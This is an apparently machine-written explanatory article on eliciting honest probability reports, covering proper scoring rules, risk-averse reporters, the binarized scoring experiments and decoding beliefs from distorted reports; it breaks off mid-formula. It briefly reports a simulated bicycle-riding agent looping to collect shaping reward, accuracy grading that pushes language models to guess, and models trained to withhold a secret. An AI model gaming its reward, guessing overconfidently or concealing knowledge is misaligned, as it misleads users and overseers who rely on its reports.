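# Correcting distorted reports by changing incentives or by decoding outputs afterward

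## Beliefs, reports and the two ways to correct a distortion

Belief elicitation means getting someone to say how likely they think an event is, so that somebody else can act on the number. Managers do it when they ask for sales forecasts, and users do it when they ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer. The person or program giving the number often receives a reward that depends on it, and the number that earns the most may not be the one they believe.

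Meteorologists noticed this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters "playing the system": it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather, so they may forecast something other than what they expect. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) includes a comment in which a forecaster in the top 1% on an online platform admitted to something similar on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A yes would bring a lot of points, while a no could only come years later, when the forecaster didn't expect to care about points any more.

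Distorted reports can be corrected in two ways. One is to change the reward so that an honest report earns the highest reward. The other is to keep the reward, learn how it distorts reports, and use that to infer the belief from the report. Brier's three-page paper contains a version of each. It proposes a new score and suggests that forecasters whose stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies should adjust the scale. Researchers still divide the work this way. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes some studies that redesign the payment and others that correct the distorted reports.

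A reporter's *belief* is the probability or answer that its information supports, even if it never states it. The *report* is what it outputs. A reporter with belief p reports R(p), where R is the *report function* under a given reward. A *distortion* is a systematic difference between report and belief, such as a habit of adding ten points, so a typing error doesn't count.

*Calibration* compares reports with the world rather than with the forecaster's beliefs. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. An honest forecaster with mistaken beliefs is badly calibrated, even though the reports aren't distorted. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished "consistency", which is how well forecasts match the forecaster's judgment, from "quality", which is how well they match what happened.

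Bad calibration is easier to detect than to explain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts at 42 locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. According to a passage quoted on Econlib, an economics website, commercial forecasters overstate rain "probably deliberately", unlike the well-calibrated National Weather Service. Bickel and Kim suspected the editing software instead. When forecasters changed a description such as "partly cloudy", a program altered the underlying numbers to fit, apparently treating all chances under 30% as much the same. If they are right, nobody was distorting the number for gain, and changing the forecasters' pay would not fix it. Reading "20%" as "about 5%" would help whether or not the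 distortion was deliberate.

### What "belief" means for a language model

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. According to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), researchers who say that a model is 80% confident mean that it has the same kind of mental state as a person who is 80% confident. If models have no such states, all these statements are false. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises another worry, that people can learn about the world from a model simply because it stores information, as an encyclopedia does, without that information being knowledge or belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

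Correcting a distortion requires less than this, only some quantity that the model's various outputs all depend on, which can be tested for. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about each case, using 500 cases from each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. The researchers then used some of the answers to infer a single hidden number for each case, and used that number to predict the other answers.

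For the most capable models, the hidden number ordered the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. For the best models, the answer to a single plain request for a probability had more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

Smolin and Wilder scaled the hidden number so that, on average, it equals the probability the model states. A model that added 0.2 to every stated probability would therefore still look perfectly coherent. The inflation would show up only in its decisions. If told to act whenever the chance exceeds 33%, it would wait until its stated probability passed about 53%. Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models' thresholds often differed from the instructed ones, and moved when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a cost. The strongest model stayed closest to its instructions. This is decent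 evidence that the best models state roughly the probability they act on, at least on questions like these.

They also found that a model's belief can shift with the reasoning it writes out first. In the two models they tested for this, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a given case came from differences in that reasoning. So p is best thought of as a model's belief at one point in one conversation, not a fixed property of the software.

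### The quadratic score, and a bonus that spoils it

Suppose the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. The reporter states a probability r. Write x = 1 if it rains and x = 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be

−(r − x)²

The best possible score is 0. A report of 0.7 scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry. This is Brier's score in its simplest form. (His original adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and counts low as good, so its numbers are twice as large and positive. Ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.)

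A reporter with belief p expects rain with probability p, so the expected score is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't involve r, so the report doesn't affect it. The term before it is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. Any other report therefore lowers the expected reward by the square of its distance from p, which makes the truthful report the only best one. Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

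The argument assumes that the reporter cares only about the expected score. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and whose fee follows a quadratic rule. Reporting 75% earns 81.25 on average but might earn only 43.75, whereas reporting 50% guarantees 75, so a cautious enough analyst will report 50%. The running example leaves out caution and distorts the reward in a simpler way.

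Suppose somebody likes high numbers. In an example from Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster about the weekend, and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain looks likely enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Boutilier's kickback is all or nothing, since it depends on where the ceremony goes. A smoother version is easier to work with: the reporter gets a bonus of b times r, whatever the weather does. The expected total is now

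−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + br

Its slope in r is −2(r − p) + b, which is zero at r = p + b/2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the report function is

R(p) = p + b/2, capped at 1

With b = 0.4, a reporter who believes 0.5 reports 0.7. Reporting 0.5 truthfully would score −0.25 + 0.20 = −0.05 on average, while reporting 0.7 scores −0.29 + 0.28 = −0.01. Reporting 0.9 would bring the average back down to −0.05. The reporter exaggerates only moderately because the squared penalty barely rises at first and then rises faster, while the bonus grows at a constant rate. Once the gap between belief and report reaches 0.2, a slight further exaggeration would add as much to the penalty as to the bonus.

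### Removing the bonus, or subtracting its effect

Whoever pays the bonus can stop paying it, which makes p the forecaster's best report again. If the bonus comes from an outsider, as it does with the hall owner, the mayor can cancel it by charging the forecaster b times r, leaving only the quadratic score. Boutilier uses the term "compensation rule" for a payment that, when added to what the expert already stands to gain, makes honest reporting the expert's best choice again.

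The alternative is to leave the bonus in place and correct the report afterward. A reader who knows that b = 0.4 subtracts 0.2 from the report, so 0.7 becomes 0.5. Boutilier considered this kind of correction but chose not to rely on it, because an expert who cares about the decision will anticipate it, and the decision maker generally ends up unsure what the expert believes. The running example avoids this problem because the bonus depends on the stated number, not on what the reader does with it.

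It doesn't escape the cap, though.

| Belief | Report when b = 0.4 | Report minus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Every belief from 0.8 up produces a report of 1. Subtraction turns all of these reports into 0.8, and knowing b exactly doesn't help, because the report is the same whether the forecaster is fairly confident or certain. This is called *pooling*. Past records can help a little. If it rained on 90% of the days when the forecaster said 1, the reader can treat the next 1 as 0.9, which is right on average but still doesn't separate the sure days from the doubtful ones. Removing the bonus before the forecaster reports does separate them. Pooling at the top also occurs outside this example. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik analysed senders who face a penalty for misrepresenting what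 they know, and found inflated claims with some pooling on the highest messages, however large the penalty.

Both remedies also depend on getting b right. Suppose the bonus is 0.4 and the mayor thinks it is 0.3. Charging 0.3 times r leaves a net bonus of 0.1, so reports come in 0.05 too high. Subtracting 0.15 instead of 0.2 leaves the inferred belief 0.05 too high as well, so the error is the same over most of the range. At the top of the range, beliefs of 0.8 and above all still produce the same report under subtraction, but only those of 0.95 and above do under the mistaken charge.

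### Four questions to ask of a distortion

Outside worked examples, no one is given the report function. Which remedy might work then depends on whether anyone knows the distortion, whether it is one-to-one, whether it is stable, and who controls the reward.

The distortion is hard to infer from a single report, because different beliefs can produce the same one. A report of 0.7 fits a belief of 0.5 with a bonus of 0.4, a belief of 0.6 with a bonus of 0.2, or a belief of 0.7 reported honestly. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) explains that under standard elicitation methods, if people have a stake in the event, infinitely many beliefs fit the same report, some higher than the report and some lower. When Democrats and Republicans give very different odds on an election, they may really disagree, or they may be overstating their own side's chances to show support.

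Tsakas gets around this by trying to detect only the direction of the distortion. After a Democrat has stated the odds of a Democratic win, for a prize that depends on accuracy, the experimenter offers a choice of two coin tosses. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The second gives exactly one of the two. Someone who values the prize more if the Democrat wins will want the prize and the donation to come together, so they will choose the first toss. The same preference leads them to overstate the odds, so choosing the first toss shows that the report was too high. It doesn't show by how much, so the experimenter has reason to doubt the report but can't correct it.

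A report function is one-to-one if no two beliefs lead to the same report. A function can be one-to-one on only part of the scale. The one in the bonus example is one-to-one below 0.8 but not from 0.8 up.

The stability of a distortion matters because a correction learned from old reports has to fit new ones. Bickel and Kim found that The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by about 3 percentage points on average from October to March and by nearly 9 from April to September. A single correction for the whole year would have been wrong in both halves. The antitrust forecaster's distortion came from the timing of one question, so there is no reason to expect it on a question that resolves next week.

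The first remedy is available only to someone who controls the reward. The mayor can offset a kickback, but someone reading a weather website can only adjust the number. A language model's developer sets the rewards in training, and the user has no control over them. This matters, for example, when models give overconfident answers or withhold knowledge. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that grading models on accuracy rewards them for guessing when they don't know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) deliberately trains models to keep a secret, such as the user's gender, while using it in their answers.

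## Changing the reward so that truthful reporting is the best choice

Brier's quadratic score is one of infinitely many scores that make honesty the best choice for a forecaster who wants a high score on average. In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage worked out what these scores have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) gave a rigorous version of the result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

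S(r, 1) is the reward for reporting r if the event happens, and S(r, 0) is the reward if it doesn't. A scoring rule is proper if no other report earns more on average than the truthful one, and strictly proper if every other report earns less on average. The quadratic score is strictly proper.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

A reporter with belief p who gives report r earns p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0) on average. For a fixed r, this is a straight line in p that runs from S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. Each possible report therefore corresponds to a line, and a reporter with belief p wants to give the report whose line is highest at p.

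Under a proper rule, the highest line at p is the one for the report p. Its height there, G(p), is what an honest reporter with belief p expects to earn. G is never below any of the lines, and it touches the line for report r at p = r. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward, so G is convex.

The construction also works in reverse, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as perhaps the best way to think about proper rules. Draw any convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1. For each report r, draw the line that touches the curve at r without crossing it. The height of that line at the right-hand edge is the payment if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the payment if it doesn't. With G′(r) for the slope of the curve at r,

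S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

All the lines lie on or below the curve, so no report can earn more than G(p) on average, and the truthful report, r = p, earns exactly G(p). If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report earns less.

The quadratic score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1. Putting these into the formulas gives S(r, 1) = −(1 − r)² and S(r, 0) = −r², the same score as before. The line for a report of 0.7 runs from −0.49 at a belief of 0 to −0.09 at a belief of 1. At a belief of 0.5, the line is at −0.29 and the curve is at −0.25, so someone who believes 0.5 but reports 0.7 scores 0.04 lower on average than if they had reported 0.5.

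For the logarithmic score, take G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), with slope log p − log(1 − p). Most of the terms cancel, leaving S(r, 1) = log r and S(r, 0) = log(1 − r). The reporter simply receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. The average cost of reporting r with belief p is

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

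The quadratic and logarithmic scores differ most near certainty. If a reporter believes an event has a probability of 0.99 but reports 1, their quadratic score is worse by 0.0001 on average. Under the logarithmic score, the same report has a 1% chance of scoring minus infinity.

This changes what happens when somebody adds a bonus of b times r. With the quadratic score and b = 0.4, every belief from 0.8 up produced a report of 1. With the logarithmic score (using natural logarithms) and the same bonus, the best report satisfies

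r − p = b × r(1 − r)

so the exaggeration shrinks to nothing at both ends of the scale. A belief of 0.5 leads to a report of about 0.60, a belief of 0.8 to 0.85, and a belief of 0.9 to 0.93. No two beliefs share a report, and a reader who knows b can recover p exactly. So even a payer who can't get rid of the bonus may be able to make the distortion reversible by choosing a different score.

Where the curve is straight, a reporter loses nothing by misreporting within that stretch. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a score that is 1 if the outcome the reporter called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. Here G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, so the curve is V-shaped. All beliefs above 0.5 lie on the same straight line, so a reporter who believes 0.75 gets the same score from saying 0.6 or 0.9. The rule is proper because honesty is never worse than misreporting, but it only gives the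 reporter a reason to name the more likely outcome.

Some natural-looking scores aren't proper. One example is the probability the reporter gave to what happened, rather than the logarithm of that probability. Someone who believes an event has a 0.7 probability would score 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7, but 0.70 by reporting 1.

### A risk-averse reporter shades toward the middle

Honesty may not be the best choice for someone who dislikes risk, like the cautious analyst in Liu and Saona's example. The investor pays the analyst 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability of success and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the analyst believes the probability is 0.75, reporting it earns either 93.75 or 43.75, while reporting 0.5 earns a certain 75.

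For most cautious analysts, the best report is somewhere in between. Suppose the analyst values money by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less. The best report is then about 0.69, which lowers the average payment by only about 0.3 and raises the payment after a failure from 43.75 to about 52. An analyst who considers only the worst case reports 0.5.

An investor who knows how the analyst values money can fix this by changing the payments. Liu and Saona credit Fang and colleagues (2010) with observing that the investor need only take a proper score and pay the amount whose *utility* equals that score. For the square-root analyst, that amount is the square of the score. After dividing by 100 to keep the amounts on the old scale, a truthful report now pays 87.89 or 19.14, while reporting 0.5 pays a sure 56.25. The square roots of the truthful payments average 8.125, and the square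 root of 56.25 is 7.5, so the analyst again does better by reporting truthfully. Squaring the score widens the gap between the payments for good and bad outcomes by just enough to offset the analyst's caution.

But the investor has to know the analyst's utility function, and a wrong guess can do more harm than no correction. An analyst who is not risk averse would report honestly under the original rule, but the squared payments make their best report 3p − 1, cut off at 0 and 1. A belief of 0.6 then leads to a report of 0.8, and any belief of two-thirds or more leads to a report of 1.

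Liu and Saona prove that, leaving aside reports of complete certainty, fixed payments that work for every degree of risk aversion can take only two forms. Either they don't depend on the report at all, or they consist of a higher amount if the outcome the analyst called likelier happens and a lower amount if it doesn't. The second form is the V-shaped rule again, which reveals only which side of 0.5 the analyst's belief is on.

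### Paying in chances of a prize

*Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gets around this result by not varying the amount of money. The payer fixes a larger and a smaller amount and rescales a proper score to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaled score is the reporter's chance of getting the larger amount.

Only two amounts of money are possible, so how the reporter values the amounts in between no longer matters. If the chance of the larger amount is m, the reporter's expected utility is m times the utility of the larger amount plus (1 − m) times the utility of the smaller one. This rises in a straight line with m whether the reporter is cautious or reckless, so the best report is the one that gives the highest overall chance of winning the larger amount. Because the score is proper, the truthful report gives that highest chance.

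The trick works with any bounded score, such as the quadratic score, but not with the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. It still assumes that the reporter prefers a higher chance of the larger amount and combines uncertainty about the event and about the lottery into one overall chance.

Economists call the quadratic version the binarized scoring rule, and many experiments use it. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether it makes people honest. The participants were University of Pittsburgh students, about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the researchers picked a red or a blue urn at random and told participants the probability that it was red, such as 8 in 10. Participants then reported the chance that the urn was red. A report of r gave them a 1 − (1 − r)² chance of winning $8 if the urn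 was red, and a 1 − r² chance if it was blue.

This is a clever design, because it sidesteps the usual problem that nobody knows what the reporter really believes. Here the right answer was on the screen, and participants only had to repeat it. (They went on to make harder guesses after seeing balls from the urn, and the patterns there were similar but weaker.)

All participants heard that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for whatever report they were considering. People who saw these chances gave a false report 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for people who didn't. If the incentives worked, seeing them should have reduced false reports, or at least not increased them.

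The gap came entirely from cases where the right answer was not 50%. In those cases, 52.8% of reports were false with the numbers on display and 20.3% without them. When the right answer was 50%, about a quarter of reports were false in both groups. With the numbers on display, false reports were also more likely to err toward 50% than toward the nearer end of the scale.

The researchers ran several variations to find out why:

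- A third group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.
- A fourth group saw the numbers and also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. False reports fell to 32.5%, and the pull toward the middle disappeared.
- In a separate test, 162 people chose directly among pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances of winning, without anyone asking them for a belief. Most didn't pick the pair with the highest overall chance, and they leaned toward pairs with similar chances in both cases.

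The last result is the most informative because it rules out confusion about what "report your belief" means. People don't value these lotteries the way the theory assumes. Separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. One participant explained that reporting 50–50 gave a 75% chance of winning the money whichever urn it was.

Part of the problem is that lying costs so little. Here are the chances for someone who believes that the urn is red with probability 0.8:

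| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents on average. But it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Someone who dislikes having a low chance of winning in one of the two cases might prefer to report 0.7.

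A different scoring rule wouldn't fix this. Subtracting the two Savage formulas shows that G′(r), the slope of the curve, equals S(r, 1) − S(r, 0). When the rewards are chances of winning, this difference must lie between −1 and 1, so the slope can rise by at most 2 over the whole scale. The penalty for a small lie depends on how fast the slope is rising at that point, and under the binarized rule the slope already rises by the full 2 at a constant rate. Any bounded rule that penalizes small lies more around 0.8 must therefore penalize them less somewhere else.

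Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as which of two outcomes is more likely. The whole penalty then applies at the point where a person switches from one answer to the other. Someone who believes an outcome has a 60% chance expects to win 60% of the time by naming it and 40% of the time by naming the other, a difference of 20 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.4 instead of 0.6 would lower the same person's chance of winning by only 4 points. The coarser question therefore gives people a stronger reason to be honest, but their answers are much less precise.

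Hiding the numbers also produced more accurate reports. But participants were then honest because they took the researchers' word that truthful reporting was best, and the carefully designed payments had little to do with it. The experiment used students and small stakes, so more experienced forecasters or a larger prize might give a different result. It is still good evidence that proving a scoring rule is proper doesn't guarantee that people will report truthfully.

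### Reward changes that leave the best behavior alone

Changing rewards can have unintended effects, as has happened in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Programmers often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because the real goal is too far off to guide early learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination, and an extra reward that had seemed reasonable led it to ride in loops, collecting the reward repeatedly.

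Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to do it in 1999, which Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarizes. Give each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

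Adding up the extra rewards shows why this is safe. The first move brings γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second brings γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which one step of discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, as long as discounting shrinks the last term to zero or the final state has a potential of zero. The program can't affect the potential of its starting state, so every way of behaving gets the same total from shaping, and the best one stays the best. For example, a cyclist riding in a loop loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

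Wiewiora proved that for common learning methods, this kind of shaping has exactly the same effect as changing the program's initial estimates of how good each state is. This can greatly reduce the exploration the program needs, or increase it if the new estimates are bad.

Because of this safety, potential-based shaping cannot correct a distortion that the best policy already contains. Suppose a reporter gets the quadratic score plus a bonus of b times r, and a programmer tries to cancel the bonus by shaping. With no discounting, the programmer gives the state just after a report of r a potential of −br and all other states a potential of 0. Making the report then adds −br to the reward, but when the outcome arrives and the episode ends, the potential returns from −br to 0 and the reporter gets br back. With b = 0.4, a reporter who believes the probability is 0.5 still does best by reporting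 0.7.

Shaping might still help a program whose reports are inaccurate because it hasn't finished learning. But changing what it would report after learning perfectly requires changing how the total reward varies with the report. Boutilier's compensation does this by subtracting reward for high reports and never adding it back.

### What the payer has to know and control

The scores so far all require somebody to find out what happened, so they can't be used for a question like whether Picasso was the best painter of the 20th century, an example from Sandroni and Shmaya. They describe a scheme by Drazen Prelec that instead pays people based on each other's answers. Each person gives an opinion and predicts what share of the others will say yes. Prelec showed that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. This guarantee is weaker than a proper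 score's because it depends on what other people do.

A proper score also doesn't guarantee that finding out the answer is worth the effort. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the quadratic rule failed to motivate enough effort when students graded each other's work. For a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely, the paper gives the scheme that motivates effort with the smallest maximum reward. Suppose a student will study the question only if doing so raises their expected score by at least 1 point, and studying reveals the answer half the time. The scheme awards 2 points for admitting ignorance, 4 for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the teacher can't award as many as 4 points, no proper rule will get the student to study.

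Motivating effort can conflict with getting precise reports. Liu and Saona looked for the bounded payments that give a risk-averse analyst the strongest incentive to do research. They found that it is enough to consider rules that treat all reports above the analyst's initial belief alike, and all reports below it alike. Under such a rule, an analyst who initially gives a project a 0.5 chance of success has good reason to investigate it, but no reason to distinguish a 0.6 chance from a 0.9 chance in the report.

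The payer also needs control over the whole reward, including whatever people do with the score afterward. Meteorologists often convert average scores into *skill scores*, which measure how far a forecaster improves on a reference such as the long-run frequency of rain, as a share of the largest possible improvement. This looks harmless, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For a single quadratic forecast with a reference of c, the skill score is

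1 − (r − x)²/(c − x)²

If it normally rains on 20% of days, the same error counts 16 times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 6%. Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of hedging shrinks as forecasts accumulate, so hedging matters most for short track records.

Finally, the reward works only if the reporter responds to it as the payer expects, and distorted reports may be hard to correct afterward. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, using the binarized rule to ask participants how likely they were to come first in a group of four at adding numbers. When the researchers left out the details of the incentives, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well, in line with the original study. When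 participants saw the details, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers could roughly reproduce this second result by moving some of the first group's reports toward the middle, but they tried and failed to recover the original gap from the distorted reports.

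## Inferring the belief from a distorted report

When nobody can change the reward, or when a new reward fails to make people honest, it may still be possible to work out the belief from the report. This is *decoding*, and the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect reports on questions where the researcher knows the right belief.
2. Use them to estimate the report function R.
3. Invert R, so that it gives the belief for each report.
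4. Apply the inverse to new reports, where the researcher doesn't know the belief.

Suppose a forecaster says 60% when the right answer is 70%, and 70% when the right answer is 84%. The next time the forecaster says 60%, the reader takes it to mean 70%. If the forecaster says 65%, which is halfway between the two reports, the reader can take it to mean 77%, which is halfway between the two right answers.

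Sometimes theory supplies the report function, so the first two steps are unnecessary. The cautious analyst who values money by its square root is an example. Under the quadratic rule, a report of r from this analyst implies a belief p with odds of

p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × √[(1 − (1 − r)²)/(1 − r²)]

The square root corrects for the analyst's caution. With this correction, a report of 0.69 gives odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a belief of about 0.75. But the correction depends on how the analyst values money, which investors rarely know.

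### Measuring the distortion with dice

*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) presents a way to correct reports without knowing this. In the experiment, each participant made 100 probability judgments about share prices and then 20 about dice.

For each share, participants saw a graph of its real price on the Amsterdam exchange from January to June of an unnamed year. They judged how likely it was that the price on December 31 fell inside a colored area of the graph. Nobody can say what a participant should believe about that. In the dice questions, two ten-sided dice produced a number from 1 to 100, and participants gave the probability that it would fall in a range such as 1 to 25, for which the correct belief is 25%.

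Both parts used the same quadratic score. A report of 30% earned 5,100 points if the statement was true and 9,100 if it was false, while a report of 100% earned 10,000 if it was true and nothing if it was false. To explain the table, Offerman and colleagues asked participants to imagine giving the same probability of March snow in Amsterdam for 100 different years, with snow in 35 of them. Saying 30% every time would earn 770,000 points, and saying 35% would earn the maximum, 772,500. The instructions then pointed out that each real question came only once, so there was no right or wrong answer and participants should choose whatever they liked best. This suits a decoding experiment, which uses the dice questions to measure how people respond to the payments, including any tendency to play safe.

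A participant's answers about dice show their report function. If they say 40% when the dice give a 30% chance, an answer of 40% on a share question probably reflects a belief of 30%. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the extra ten points come from caution about money or from treating small chances as larger than they are. But every participant has to answer a fairly long series of extra questions.

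The researchers also varied the payments. One group earned one euro per 500 points on a single statement picked at random from the 120, so one answer could be worth up to €20. A second group earned one euro per 60,000 points on the total of all 120 scores, so the maximum was still €20, but each answer was worth at most 17 cents. A third group was paid like the second, but its instructions asked for "a number" instead of a probability judgment. Within each group, the dice and share questions paid in the same way. This was necessary because someone who plays safe with €20 at stake may not do so for 17 cents, and a report function measured under one scheme then wouldn't fit the other.

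The experiment had 93 participants. The dice probabilities ranged from 5% to 100%. Participants answered 50% to 15.3% of the questions, though it was the right answer to only 5% of them. The method was effective at recovering beliefs from other reports, but a report of 50% could come from several different beliefs.

Corrected answers are harder to check on questions like the share prices, where the right belief is unknown. One test is whether a person's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to 1. If the square-root analyst thinks three outcomes are equally likely, the quadratic rule leads them to report about 0.37 for each, which adds up to 1.12. Decoding turns each 0.37 back into 0.33.

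Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, applied this kind of test to beliefs about a simple two-player game. Correcting for risk aversion made the reports from a scoring rule add up better. However, people who were asked what they thought, with no payment for accuracy, gave answers that were as accurate and added up as well as those from the five incentive methods tested. The paid answers were better only at predicting participants' own choices in the game. This weakens the practical case for paying people and then correcting their answers, at least where they have no particular reason to lie.

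### Three conditions for exact recovery

Decoding recovers the belief exactly if the report function is one-to-one, the reader knows it, and it is the same in new cases as in those used to measure it.

A function without jumps is one-to-one only if reports always rise with belief or always fall. The reports can still be far from what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who always reports 1 − p, saying 30% when they believe 70%, is as easy to decode as an honest one. Decoding is much harder when a forecaster says 50% whenever they feel unsure, even if most of their reports are close to what they believe.

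The reader has to know R over the whole range of the new reports. Dice questions whose lowest probability is 5% reveal little about how someone reports a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The last condition is the most demanding. Moving from dice to share prices assumes that a person who believes a share has a 70% chance of ending up in the colored area will report it the same way they report a 70% chance with dice. People may treat the two differently because they know the odds of the dice but can only guess at those of the share. If they do, the decoded number is the dice probability they treat as equivalent to the share's chance, which reflects both their belief and their feelings about unknown odds.

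Another advantage of dice is that we know the right belief as well as the outcome. For most real forecasters, we have only a record of reports and outcomes. Adjusting the reports to fit that record improves the forecasts, as with The Weather Channel's 20%, but it doesn't show what the forecasters believed. Temperature scaling, which divides a language model's raw output scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities, is a correction of this kind. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, face a related problem. They know which statements are true but have to assume that the model "knows" it too.

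### Noise grows where the report function is flat

People round their answers, change their minds and make slips, so a report is really R(p) + e, where e is a random error. Inverting R then gives approximately

p + e/R′(p)

where R′(p) is the slope of the report function at p. For the square-root analyst, the slope at 0.5 is 0.75, so a slip of three percentage points in the report becomes an error of four points in the inferred belief. A slope of 0.1 multiplies every error by ten. Rounding to the nearest whole percent, which moves a report by up to half a point, could then move the inferred belief by up to five. Averaging repeated reports helps if their errors are independent, but it would take 100 of them to match the precision of a single undistorted report.

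Decoding can therefore do more harm than good, even with perfect knowledge of R. Take a very cautious reporter with R(p) = 0.45 + 0.1p, whose reports typically vary by two percentage points. The decoded belief is typically off by 20 points. If the true belief is 0.9, the report is about 0.54, which is off by 36 points, so decoding still helps. If the true belief is 0.6, the report is about 0.51, which is off by only nine points, so the reader would usually do better to use the report without decoding it.

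Errors in measuring R grow in the same way. If a participant's answer to a dice question is off by two points, the estimated curve is off by about two points there, and the inferred belief is off by that error divided by the slope. Fitting a smooth curve through all the dice answers helps because the errors partly cancel.

Where the report function has a slope above 1, an error in the report causes a smaller error in the inferred belief. In the earlier example where an investor wrongly corrected for caution, the analyst reported 3p − 1, so a three-point error in the report would shift the inferred belief by only one point. But reports can't go below 0 or above 1, so a report function that is steep in one place has to be shallow somewhere else. This analyst's reports reach 1 at a belief of two-thirds and stay there for all higher beliefs.

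### Recovering probabilities from a classifier trained on the wrong reward

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, derived an exact correction for a reward that isn't proper. An image classifier gives each possible label a score, and the scores add up to 1. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its *loss*, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The usual loss is −log q, where q is the score of the correct label. This is the logarithmic score again, so the expected loss is lowest when the classifier's scores equal the true probabilities.

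The focal loss is

−(1 − q)^γ log q

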